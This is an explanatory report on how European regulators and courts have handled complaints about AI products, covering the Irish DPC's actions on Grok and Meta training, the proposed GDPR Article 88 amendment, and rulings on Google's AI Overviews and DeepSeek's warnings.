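The Data Protection Commission (DPC) first tried to negotiate, then applied to the High Court in early August. In *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), the DPC wrote that it had never used its section 134 power before and that no other lead authority had taken such action. LegalTechTalk dates the filing to 6 August, but the DPC dates the proceedings to 8 August, the day it announced that X had agreed to suspend the training. On either account, X agreed within about two days of the filing.

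The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that the court struck out the case on 4 September because X had agreed to keep its undertaking permanently. An undertaking to a court is stronger than a promise to a regulator, because breaking it can be contempt of court.

But X promised less than the news coverage suggested. Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch 'illegal' AI training plan* describes a permanent halt to training Grok on European users' public posts. As the DPC worded it, the undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 and did not mention posts that X might process later. Stopping training also does not remove what a model has already learned.

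The High Court case also ended without a ruling on whether the training was lawful. Seven months later, in April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into that question. X did not change its practice outside Europe. In June 2026, Grok was still training on US users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

### AI agents and private messages

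When people connect an AI agent to their email, it can read what others have written to them. The senders probably do not know the agent exists, and they cannot opt out of training by a company they have no account with.

In autumn 2026, the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information about third parties gathered through its agent Grok Bot, which the DPC called a serious concern. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cites mid-November reporting by POLITICO. EconoTimes does not give the date of the request, so the response time is unknown. The headline of Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the restriction as applying "vorerst" (for the time being).

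On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several technology companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages, and had now clearly committed not to. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data, such as health information, though the DPC is still in talks on that and other issues.

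The DPC's statement covers only the use of data for training. An agent may still read a friend's messages, summarise them and mistakenly forward them to the wrong person. The DPC intends to keep examining the other data protection problems that agents raise, but has announced no commitments on them.

### Which changes began with complaints

| Case | What came before the change | What the authority wanted | Time to change | What the company changed |
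|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Press reports of a data leak, then an order by the regulator | A stop to processing Italian users' data until OpenAI met nine conditions | 29 days from the order | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age check |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Talks with the DPC from March, noyb's complaints in June | A delay to the training | 8 days from the complaints, about 3 months from Meta's first notice to the DPC | An 11-month pause, then better notices and objections, less identifiable data, output filters |
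| Grok's training on posts, 2024 | Talks with the DPC, complaints by consumer groups, then a court application | A stop to training on Europeans' posts | At most about 2 days from the application | Training on posts from a twelve-week period stopped, later permanently |
| Grok Bot, 2026 | A request by the DPC | A stop to training on data about third parties | Unknown | Training on that data suspended |
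| Private messages, 2026 | Talks with the DPC | No training on private messages | Some weeks | Several companies dropped their plans |

Regulators began the Italian case on their own, and no complaint appears to have led to the Grok Bot suspension or the December commitments. Complaints played a part in the two cases from 2024, but they were not the only factor in either.

In the X case, several consumer organisations had complained and asked for interim orders before the DPC went to court, according to Pinsent Masons. These complaints may have encouraged the DPC to act, but the only evidence for this is that they came first. noyb's nine complaints about X cannot have caused the suspension, because noyb filed them after X had agreed to it. noyb filed them because it thought the DPC had avoided the core violations. The inquiry that the DPC opened the following April at least addressed lawfulness.

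The cases suggest how a complainant can improve the odds of a quick result. noyb complained about Meta almost three weeks before the training was due to start, which gave the authorities a deadline and time to act before it. By the time the DPC took X to court, X had been processing posts for three months. A complaint should arrive before a launch if possible, ask for one temporary step, and give the date the harm begins. Sending the evidence to the lead authority also helps, since it may already be negotiating with the company.

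### The Irish regulator's voluntary supervision

The commitments of December 2026 came out of regular contact between Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the large technology companies based in Dublin. In its September 2026 report on AI, the DPC calls this system a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". In a regulatory sandbox, companies develop or test products under a regulator's guidance. In the Irish version, a company voluntarily presents a planned product, ideally before using anyone's data. DPC staff read the company's briefings, risk assessments and technical documents, then recommend changes.

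The company does not have to follow a recommendation, but the DPC can take stronger measures. The DPC has said its options range from a recommendation to pause a launch up to a court order.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and most of these contacts ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI makes up 25% of the DPC's dealings with companies, and generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, accounts for 79% of that share. Generative AI therefore makes up about a fifth of the regulator's dealings with companies.

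Transparency came up more than any other issue, featuring in 72% of the supervisors' decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Companies sometimes argued for disclosing little, for example because criminals could evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC replied that companies must inform people before using their data, and that explaining later does not make up for failing to do so. It also objected to notices that are hard to find or that describe features people do not use.

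The strongest argument for this system is that it covers products nobody outside the company knows about. Users could hardly have complained about a plan to train on their messages if the company had not announced it. Complaints normally come after launch, when the data is already in the model and expensive to remove.

The system has serious drawbacks for anyone who wants to rely on its results, most obviously secrecy. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* noted that the DPC did not name the companies that made the December commitments. Someone who uses a large technology company's email assistant therefore cannot tell whether that company has promised anything, and so cannot complain that it broke its promise.

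The Data Protection Commission was slightly more open in 2025, when it entered its AI strategy in the innovation category of an international privacy award. In its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), it counted 97 recommendations and named ten of the companies that received them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple. It did not disclose which company received which recommendation, or how many the companies adopted.

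Some confidentiality may be justified, because companies will not volunteer unfinished plans if competitors can read them. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, recommends strong protection for commercially sensitive information in regulatory sandboxes, along with restraint in enforcement. But it also recommends publishing exit reports or summaries. The DPC could publish a page on each commitment, naming the company and what it had agreed to, and still keep the product documents private.

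Commitments also set no precedent. The DPC has declared that training on private messages breaks the GDPR, but no court has tested that view, and a company that made no commitment could dispute it. The Cross-Border Data Forum also distinguishes improving particular practices from formal enforcement that clarifies the rules for the whole market. A High Court ruling against X would have helped anyone complaining about the next company to train on its users' posts.

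Complainants have no formal part in supervision. The DPC defines it as work outside complaints and inquiries, so a GDPR complainant's right to hear about progress does not cover it. noyb was entitled to learn what became of its complaints about Meta, but not to join the talks on how Meta could resume training. Complainants also cannot easily challenge an informal recommendation in court, because it is not a binding decision about them.

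A regulator that has advised on a product before launch may also find it awkward to rule later that the product was illegal. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the regulator will be lenient. The DPC, for example, took X to court after long discussions with the company. A complainant who suspects that earlier advice is delaying a case can ask their local authority to raise the concern with the DPC.

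### Few of the changes concern what a model says

Almost everything the companies agreed to concerns the data that goes into a model or what they tell people about it. The Italian conditions covered notices, legal grounds, data rights and children's access. X's 2024 and 2026 promises and the December commitments all restrict training data. Meta's output filters are the one clear exception, because they act on what the model shows users. But a requirement to have filters does not set a standard for the model's behaviour unless it specifies what they must block and how often they may fail.

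The GDPR makes this pattern likely. An authority can easily tell a company not to use certain data and check its records for compliance, but specifying what a chatbot may say about millions of people is much harder. Supervisors also mostly examine a product before launch, when they can read documents about the training data but have seen few of the answers that users will get.

Restrictions on data affect behaviour indirectly. A model that never trained on private emails cannot recite them, but it can still invent a criminal conviction for someone, give dangerous advice or, as an agent, send a message its user did not want sent.

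Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company has kept a promise about training. Users could put an invented phrase in their private messages and later ask the model to complete it. If the model does so without access to the messages, that is strong evidence that the company trained on them. A failed attempt proves little, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

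Urgent measures under the GDPR can cover a chatbot's outputs as well as its training data, because generating a statement about an identifiable person is also processing. The Data Protection Commission (2026) has already begun to examine outputs, opening an inquiry in February 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok. A complainant in the Norwegian man's position could ask for an interim order that stops the chatbot from attributing crimes to people who are not public figures until the authority decides the case. The company might object that such an order would also block some true statements, but an authority could more easily accept this for a few months than permanently.

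## What to do when a complaint stalls

The Norwegian man's complaint reached Ireland by the end of June 2025, and noyb has recorded no developments since. Cross-border cases often take years, so a long wait does not prove anything has gone wrong. A better test is whether the authority has done any work, such as questioning the company or starting a draft decision.

Complainants can sue an authority that has told them nothing for three months, so it is sensible to write to it every three months and ask which authority holds the file, whether it has questioned the company, and when it expects to produce a draft decision. If the reply answers none of these questions, the case has probably stalled.

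| What the complainant sees | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A letter about a transfer, then silence | The lead authority has not started work | Ask the local authority to send a formal request for a progress report |
| Standard letters about workload | Too few staff or too many complaints | Send a shorter complaint with the tests attached, then consider suing for inaction |
| A proposal to close the case because the product has changed | The authority sees no need for an order | Repeat the tests and object before the deadline |
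| A reference number from the Commission, then silence | No duty to decide, and possibly political caution | Complain to a national authority as well, or to the European Ombudsman |
| A suggestion to wait for a new law | Lawmakers are changing the rules | Ask for a ruling on what the company has already done |

### Files waiting in another country

After a transfer, the local authority can no longer decide the case alone, but it can press the lead authority by sending a formal request for assistance under Article 61 of the GDPR. If the lead authority does not report on its progress within a month, the local authority may impose a provisional measure in its own country without having to prove urgency. Norway's authority sent Ireland's such a request before it banned Meta's behavioural ads in 2023. Complainants can ask their local authority to send a request, and one paragraph is enough, but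 the authority does not have to agree.

Understaffing at a regulator is harder for complainants to fix. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that critics call Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) under-resourced and reluctant to enforce. It also cites a figure from Max Schrems that the DPC dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. "Dismisses" is misleading if the figure includes settlements, which end most of the cross-border complaints the DPC concludes. But a settlement does not establish whether the company broke the law, so the figure still suggests that a complainant is unlikely to get a ruling.

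Article 52 of the GDPR requires every country to give its authority enough staff and money. If a government fails to do so, people can report it to the European Commission, which can take the country to court. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission hesitates to open such cases for fear of upsetting national governments. A complainant will usually gain more by making the case easy to decide. The complaint can allege a single breach and include records of tests that an official can repeat in an hour, along with a draft of the order.

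### More complaints than staff can handle

The DPC received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. The number of cases it concluded rose by only 12%, so new cases outnumbered concluded ones by more than 4,400, up from roughly 700 the year before. Luxembourg's authority, which supervises Amazon, recorded 40% more complaints in 2025, according to Tageblatt's *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen* (2026).

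Part of the Irish surge comes from people who use AI to write their submissions, as Brennan reported in June 2026. A chatbot can stretch a simple grievance into twenty pages of legal argument, some of it wrong, and staff still have to read it all. Anyone who drafts with AI should check every article it cites and cut anything that doesn't help prove the breach.

Authorities can refuse "excessive" requests or charge for them, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited this power. In case C-416/23, Austria's authority had turned away a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court ruled in January 2025 that the authority has to show abusive intent and cannot rely on the number of complaints alone. It added that countries must give their authorities the means to deal with all the complaints they receive. A campaign group that files similar complaints about several chatbots is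 therefore fairly safe from being refused or charged, but someone who uses software to send hundreds of near-identical ones might not be.

### Pressure from the United States

Zenner and Koomen describe two cases in which the European Commission gave way to American pressure. In 2025 it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act after the United States threatened tariffs. In early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally postponed a fine on Google's search business that officials had already prepared.

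The ChatGPT designation is a less certain example. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that the Commission began assessing ChatGPT in October 2025 and had been expected to finish by March 2026. Meanwhile, a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed technology companies for their messages with EU officials who enforce the DSA. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August, several months late, but nothing public shows that the subpoenas caused the delay. It also sent its first information requests to AI model providers that month, so the pressure has not stopped enforcement.

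All these cases concern the Commission, which enforces digital law while negotiating trade with Washington, but the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of governments. Political pressure is therefore a greater risk for complaints under the DSA and the AI Act, and a complainant cannot easily force the Commission to decide a complaint. If the conduct also involves personal data, the complainant can file a parallel GDPR complaint, which gives them a right to an answer.

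A complainant can also go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. This is free, but the complainant must contact the Commission first. The Ombudsman can find that the Commission was wrong to ignore a letter or took unreasonably long, but cannot order it to open a case.

### Suing the authority

Article 78 of the GDPR allows a complainant to sue an authority for not handling a complaint, and also to challenge a binding decision such as a rejection. The case goes to a court in the authority's country. This makes suing harder after a transfer, because the authority that should be investigating may be in Dublin while the complainant lives in Oslo. A suit against the local authority is easier to bring but may produce only a progress letter.

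Suing the data protection authority can work. In January 2019 noyb complained that the music service Spotify had not fully answered a request for personal data. Sweden's authority still had not decided the case in 2022, so noyb sued the authority and won in a Stockholm court. In June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-26/22 that an authority must examine a complaint with all due diligence, and that national courts must be able to review the substance of its decision in full. The case concerned two Germans who had come out of insolvency. The credit agency SCHUFA kept that fact on file for three years, although the public register deletes it after six months. The authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, arguing that a complaint was much like a petition, so a court could check only whether it had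 replied. Under this ruling, an authority that rejects a complaint about a chatbot without trying the prompts or questioning the company would struggle to defend its decision.

An authority may decline to penalise a company even when a complainant proves a breach. Case C-768/21 concerned a savings bank employee who had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The Hesse data protection authority took no further action. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or any other corrective measure if none is necessary. In exceptional cases, this can be true when the company acted as soon as it learned of the breach and made sure that it ended and would not recur.

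AI companies will probably rely on this ruling, since OpenAI already argues that web search has improved ChatGPT's accuracy. The condition that the breach must not recur is difficult for them to meet, because web search does not rule this out. A complainant who repeats the test after every update and sends the authority the results gives it a reason to act.

### Going to a civil court

Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a company in the country where they live. The one-stop-shop does not apply to civil courts, so someone living in Norway can sue OpenAI there even while Ireland handles the complaint. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 (C-132/21) that people can pursue a complaint and a lawsuit at the same time. It ruled in September 2025 (C-655/23) that national law determines whether a civil court can forbid future conduct.

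Consumer groups can also sue in their own name. German law allows this without a mandate from any particular user, and the Court of Justice accepted the arrangement in a 2022 case against Meta (C-319/20).

In May 2025, when Meta was about to end the pause in its AI training, the consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked Cologne's Higher Regional Court for an urgent injunction. The court heard both sides and Hamburg's data protection authority on 22 May, and refused the injunction the next day, four days before the training began.

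The court made only a summary assessment, as is normal in urgent proceedings. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest in training AI and saw no milder method that would work as well. In weighing that interest against users' rights, it relied on several facts:

- Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could often find anyway.
- It had taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.
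- It had told users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private.

The consumer centre also argued that Meta was combining data from two services without consent, which the Digital Markets Act forbids. The court disagreed because Meta was not linking a particular person's data across the two, though it acknowledged there was no case law on the point. The part of the ruling most open to challenge concerns sensitive data, such as health details in a post about somebody else. The judges held that the GDPR's ban on using such data would take effect only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it, which most people mentioned in other people's posts will never know they need to do.

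The consumer centre got a ruling within weeks, but the judges refused the injunction, relying on the EDPB's opinion on AI models and noting that the Irish regulator was not taking action against Meta. The refusal was final, although the centre could still bring a full lawsuit, with more time for evidence and a possible reference to the Court of Justice. Anyone planning a similar case should first find out what the lead authority thinks.

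Hamburg's authority then dropped its own plan for urgent proceedings. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied for an injunction from a court in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein at the end of June, a month after the training started. The court refused in August 2025 because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. Groups that want an injunction should have their papers ready when a company announces its plan.

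noyb had meanwhile sent Meta a formal warning in May, threatening a collective action. Such actions rest on an EU directive, in force across the bloc since June 2023, that lets approved organisations seek injunctions and compensation for many consumers at once. Austria and Ireland approved noyb in 2024. The AI Act added itself to the list of laws the directive covers, so an approved group might be able to sue a model provider over a skipped safety evaluation, the fault the Commission's public complaints tool excludes. The group would have to show that the breach harmed consumers' collective interests, which could be difficult before an accident has happened.

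### The proposed GDPR amendment on AI training

The EU is changing the law that most complaints about training rely on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would name the development and operation of AI as a possible legitimate interest, subject to a necessity and balancing test and an "unconditional right to object", according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

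The Council, which represents the member states, first removed the article. In April 2026, Agence Europe described the matter as settled in its headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Denmark complained that removing the article and making other changes to the AI rules left little simplification, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

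Then, in September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, brought the article back as Article 88bis. The member states approved a version of it on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole package. Germany did so because it wanted an impact assessment and different cookie rules, not because it opposed the AI clause, and noyb counts it among the clause's supporters.

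noyb calls the clause a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use decades of chats and social media posts without consent, including data about people who were never their customers, as long as the use happens "in the context" of AI. It dismisses the Council's safeguards, a right to object and a duty to organise compliance, as rules that already apply to everyone. It also expects the change to help American and Chinese companies most, because few European firms hold comparable amounts of data.

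Supporters reply that the clause writes down what regulators already accept. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that it removes legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development. Zenner and Koomen point out that the members of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, include several large technology companies. Osborne Clarke expects more legal certainty without "a fundamental policy reversal". According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor agreed in February 2026 that legitimate interest can cover AI training but considered the new article unnecessary.

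Under the EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted in November, a company must meet three conditions: it has a lawful and clearly stated interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and people's rights do not outweigh it. Article 88bis would largely settle the first condition. The third, the balancing test, would remain, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so noyb's claim that AI processing would "automatically be lawful" goes too far.

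noyb is right that the safeguards add little. The right to object in the Council's text is the existing one in Article 21, which people must justify by their particular situation and which a company can refuse on compelling grounds. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right. On this point the governments' version protects people less than the proposal that noyb was already fighting.

The clause would mostly confirm the Cologne court's decision on public posts, but it could matter more for private data. The DPC declared in December that training on private messages breaks the GDPR, and a company might reopen that argument once the law names AI as a legitimate interest.

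The clause has opponents beyond campaigners. Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to it during the Council's talks, the last three because the GDPR does not otherwise single out one technology (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Europe's teaching unions urged governments to reject it in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance, 64% opposed using personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). Companies can often do this already, so respondents may have been objecting to the practice more than to the amendment.

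### What the amendment would mean for complaints

Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, according to Ströbele Romero, so the law is unlikely to change before the middle of 2027.

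Authorities normally judge past conduct under the law in force at the time, unless the new law provides otherwise. The DPC could therefore still find a breach in its inquiry into Grok's training, open since April 2025, even if the law is amended. An order to stop would be harder to justify if the amendment made the same training lawful, and X could argue that a milder law should reduce any fine. Complainants should state when the company used the data and ask for a formal finding about that period as well as an order for the future.

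Article 88bis is much less relevant to complaints about false statements, because they rest on the accuracy rule and the article deals with the legal basis for using data. These complaints have also gained some support under current law. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, recommends that companies collect training data from reliable sources, record its date and validate it before use. A complainant could ask whether the company did any of this.

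The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. Anyone who needs to know what data a company holds should ask now.

One part of the Council's text, which could help complainants, would allow sensitive data in training material only if it got there incidentally. According to Cornelißen, a company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Outsiders could partly check compliance by asking a chatbot about the health or religion of volunteers who agreed to the test. The rule would not cover an invented murder conviction, because the GDPR does not class criminal records among its special categories of sensitive data.

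## Complaints about AI-written answers in search and chat

noyb's complaints about false statements by ChatGPT are still waiting for a decision in Dublin. Meanwhile, authorities and courts elsewhere have ruled on AI-written answers under other laws. Most of these cases concern Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine generates and places above the list of links. Italy's competition authority has also used consumer law against the companies behind three chatbots.

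### The DSA complaint about AI Overviews

In September 2025 an alliance of media associations, journalists' unions and campaign groups complained to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, about Google's AI Overviews. *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) names BDZV, which represents more than 300 German media brands, and AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated systems, among the members. The alliance wanted the European Commission to open proceedings against Google.

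Much of the complaint is about lost advertising revenue. The alliance argued that Google uses journalists' work to write summaries that compete with that work, and that readers who get their answer at the top of the page no longer click through to the publisher. According to heise's *AI summaries*, the alliance also argued that Google's technology is opaque and that AI has repeatedly spread false or invented content.

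No DSA rule requires a search engine's answers to be true, so the alliance had to present false summaries and the loss of readers as systemic risks to media diversity, freedom of expression and democratic debate. This complaint is much harder to decide than the LinkedIn one, where the DSA banned the exact practice. The Commission would have to judge whether Google had properly assessed the risks before launching the feature and done enough to reduce them. Google says it did assess them, but AlgorithmWatch calls the details "mysterious".

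The German coordinator could do little more than pass the complaint on. In Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 6. Sitzung des Beirates* (2025), the minutes of its advisory board, an official estimated that 85% of complaints concern services based outside Germany. The coordinator emailed one complaint to the Commission in 2025, which may have been this one. Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026), published nine months after the complaint, describes Commission proceedings against X, Shein, Snapchat and four pornography sites, but does not mention AI Overviews. The report covers recent developments and may leave out files that the Commission is still examining.

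### Fewer summaries of political topics

Google had said it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch still easily got them when it searched for information about the German government, and several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Political searches produced AI Overviews less often in later tests, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*.

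AlgorithmWatch thought Google might have been responding to the complaint or belatedly reducing the risks for some other reason. It published no counts, and AI Overviews vary from one search to the next, so the size of the drop is also unclear. Google had its own reason to act, because the summaries broke its stated policy. Unlike with LinkedIn, the Commission does not appear to have questioned Google first.

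A campaign group could get better evidence by running the same 200 political searches every day, starting several weeks before it files a complaint. It would record how many searches produce a summary and how many summaries contain a false statement. A sudden drop in either number would not prove the complaint caused it, but the group could compare the date of the drop with any contact between Google and the authorities.

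Google's policy on political topics is closer to a behavioural standard than anything the alliance is reported to have requested. It covers every user, and outsiders could test it if Google defined "political". But Google can change the policy at any time. The DSA offers a way to make such a promise binding. Prabhat Agarwal, who leads DSA enforcement at the Commission, told the German advisory board that AliExpress, an online marketplace, had made far-reaching commitments. The Commission monitors them, and a breach can lead directly to penalties. The alliance could ask for Google's policy to be made a commitment of the same kind.

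AlgorithmWatch also tried to get internal data from Google. A DSA rule that took effect in late October 2025 lets non-commercial researchers request such data from very large services to study systemic risks. On the first day, AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google. By June 2026 the German coordinator had forwarded three requests under this rule to its Irish counterpart, which had refused one and left two open. The German coordinator did not name the applicants. If AlgorithmWatch's request succeeds, the data will help more with the claim about lost readers than with the one about false answers.

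### Competition complaints

According to SiliconANGLE's *Publisher group files EU antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2025), the Independent Publishers Alliance and two other organisations had already filed a competition complaint with the Commission on 30 June 2025. They asked for an interim measure to stop the harm while the Commission investigated.

On 9 December the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether Google pays publishers fairly, whether publishers can keep their content out of AI answers without losing access to other Google services, and whether Google unfairly stops rivals from training on YouTube videos (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. The publishers' complaint had raised much the same issues five months earlier, so it probably contributed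 to the decision to open the inquiry. Google replied that the case "risks stifling innovation". The European Publishers Council has since filed its own complaint and wants a new payment system, according to heise's *European publishers take action against Google's AI Overviews*.

The UK's competition authority has got further. In June 2026 it required Google to let publishers keep their content out of the summaries, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. A publisher can check compliance by opting out and searching for its own articles. The requirement covers which sources Google uses but not whether the summaries are accurate, and they could become less accurate if the most reliable news sites opt out.

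German competition law might cover false answers more directly. In September 2025 a group of plastic surgeons asked a Frankfurt court to stop an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges refused because the summary was not false when read in full. They added that an objectively wrong summary could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominant position in search. This reasoning could help a clinic that loses patients because of a false summary, but probably not a private person whom a summary falsely calls a criminal.

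### The German media regulators

Germany's 14 state media authorities enforce a treaty between the states that protects media diversity. In mid-January 2026 they opened proceedings against Google and Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine. Google disputed the authorities' power to act and pointed to the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority, according to heise's *AI Overviews*.

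The authorities' joint commission, ZAK, announced its decision on 14 July. It held that AI summaries and chatbot answers are the provider's own content, so the DSA rule that shields platforms from liability for other people's content does not apply, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*. ZAK also considered that such services can be "media intermediaries" because they choose which sources and links people see. Services that qualify have to explain how they choose them.

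ZAK found that Google had broken the treaty's transparency rules and its ban on discrimination, because the summaries push links to journalism down the page. It faulted Perplexity only for missing disclosures and for having no representative in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. The rulings took effect immediately, though Google said it would appeal.

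Google therefore has to disclose more about how it selects content and stop favouring its own summaries over other people's links. The press accounts do not describe a layout that would satisfy the regulators. The Decoder doubts that moving links higher would help, since studies show that people rarely click on them once they have an answer. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion for the media authorities, recommends a separate legal category for AI search engines.

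The reported decision does not require summaries to be accurate. Google could publish a full explanation of its selection method and give links more room while its summaries still named the wrong chancellor. But the media regulators decided within about six months, because they applied their own law and did not need the Commission or an Irish authority to act.

### The Munich ruling on false summaries

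A publishing company in Munich and its subsidiary took Google to court over two AI-written search summaries. On 20 January 2026 somebody searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It associated the publishers with unrelated companies that had a bad reputation and cited a law firm's article that did not mention them. A search six days later produced a similar answer.

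The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, but on 10 February the search still produced much the same claims. In reply to the letter, Google said it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction. It prohibits Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary in AI Overviews. These include claims that the companies run scams, trap customers in subscriptions, demand payment twice and often change names to avoid being traced. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

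Google had argued that it was only showing other people's information, so it had to act only against obvious violations that somebody reported. The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The summary had its own wording and structure, with a section of advice on what customers should do.
- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made.
- Google could have checked the summary against those pages without contacting their authors.
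- People can use a search engine perfectly well without AI summaries, so the special protection that German courts give to search results was not needed.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that users' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

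The judges noted that the summary itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A company that displays a prominent warning could try to argue that its case is different for that reason, though the court's other reasons would still apply. The court also did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains about it, because the publishers had complained. It is therefore safer for anyone in their position to report the false summary and keep proof of the date.

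By the time of the ruling, Google's summaries no longer contained the claims, and one even warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies. The court still ruled against Google because it had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for repetition and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. OpenAI has used a similar defence in the Norwegian case.

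The publishers lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this claim damaging in itself, so the publishers had to prove it false, and their sworn statement did not cover it. The second was an accusation that appeared in neither summary and that readers could only have inferred.

The case took about four months from the first summary to the ruling. The GDPR did not apply because the claimants were companies, so the court used German law on business reputation. An individual could rely on the GDPR, which generally takes precedence over national law, and a court might then reason differently. Google has said it will appeal this ruling too.

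### Italian consumer law and warnings about invented answers

In April 2025 the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot can invent things. The site's notice, "Generated by AI, for reference only", appeared in English even when people wrote in Italian. The AGCM is separate from the Garante, the data protection authority that blocked DeepSeek.

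DeepSeek replied that no company had found a way to eliminate false answers and that its users already had enough warning. It nevertheless offered commitments, and AGCM (2025) made them binding on 16 December without finding that the company had broken the law. The wording appears in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025). In translation, the Italian warnings read:

- permanently below the box where people type: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies."
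- after answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance: "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy."

DeepSeek also had to repeat the general warning on its registration page and translate its terms of use into Italian. It had 90 days to comply, and the commitments have no end date. A breach can bring a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a business suspension of up to 30 days.

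In its last commitment, DeepSeek promised to reduce invented answers by filtering poor material out of its training data, training the model on specially written questions and answers, penalising invented answers during training, and prioritising authoritative sources in web searches. The AGCM praised this as an improvement to the models themselves but considered the warnings enough on their own to settle the case.

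DeepSeek's commitment sets no target, starting error rate or test questions, and it describes some of the measures as already done. DeepSeek could reduce false answers from 10% to 9.9% and claim to have kept its promise, and the AGCM would have trouble proving otherwise. A better version would have specified a few hundred Italian questions on medicine, law and finance and required DeepSeek to publish its error rate on them before and after the measures.

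The training commitment could still matter more than the warnings, because it would also improve chatbots that other companies build on DeepSeek's models, and those chatbots do not have to show DeepSeek's banner. In Italy, few people may see the banner anyway because of the Garante's ban.

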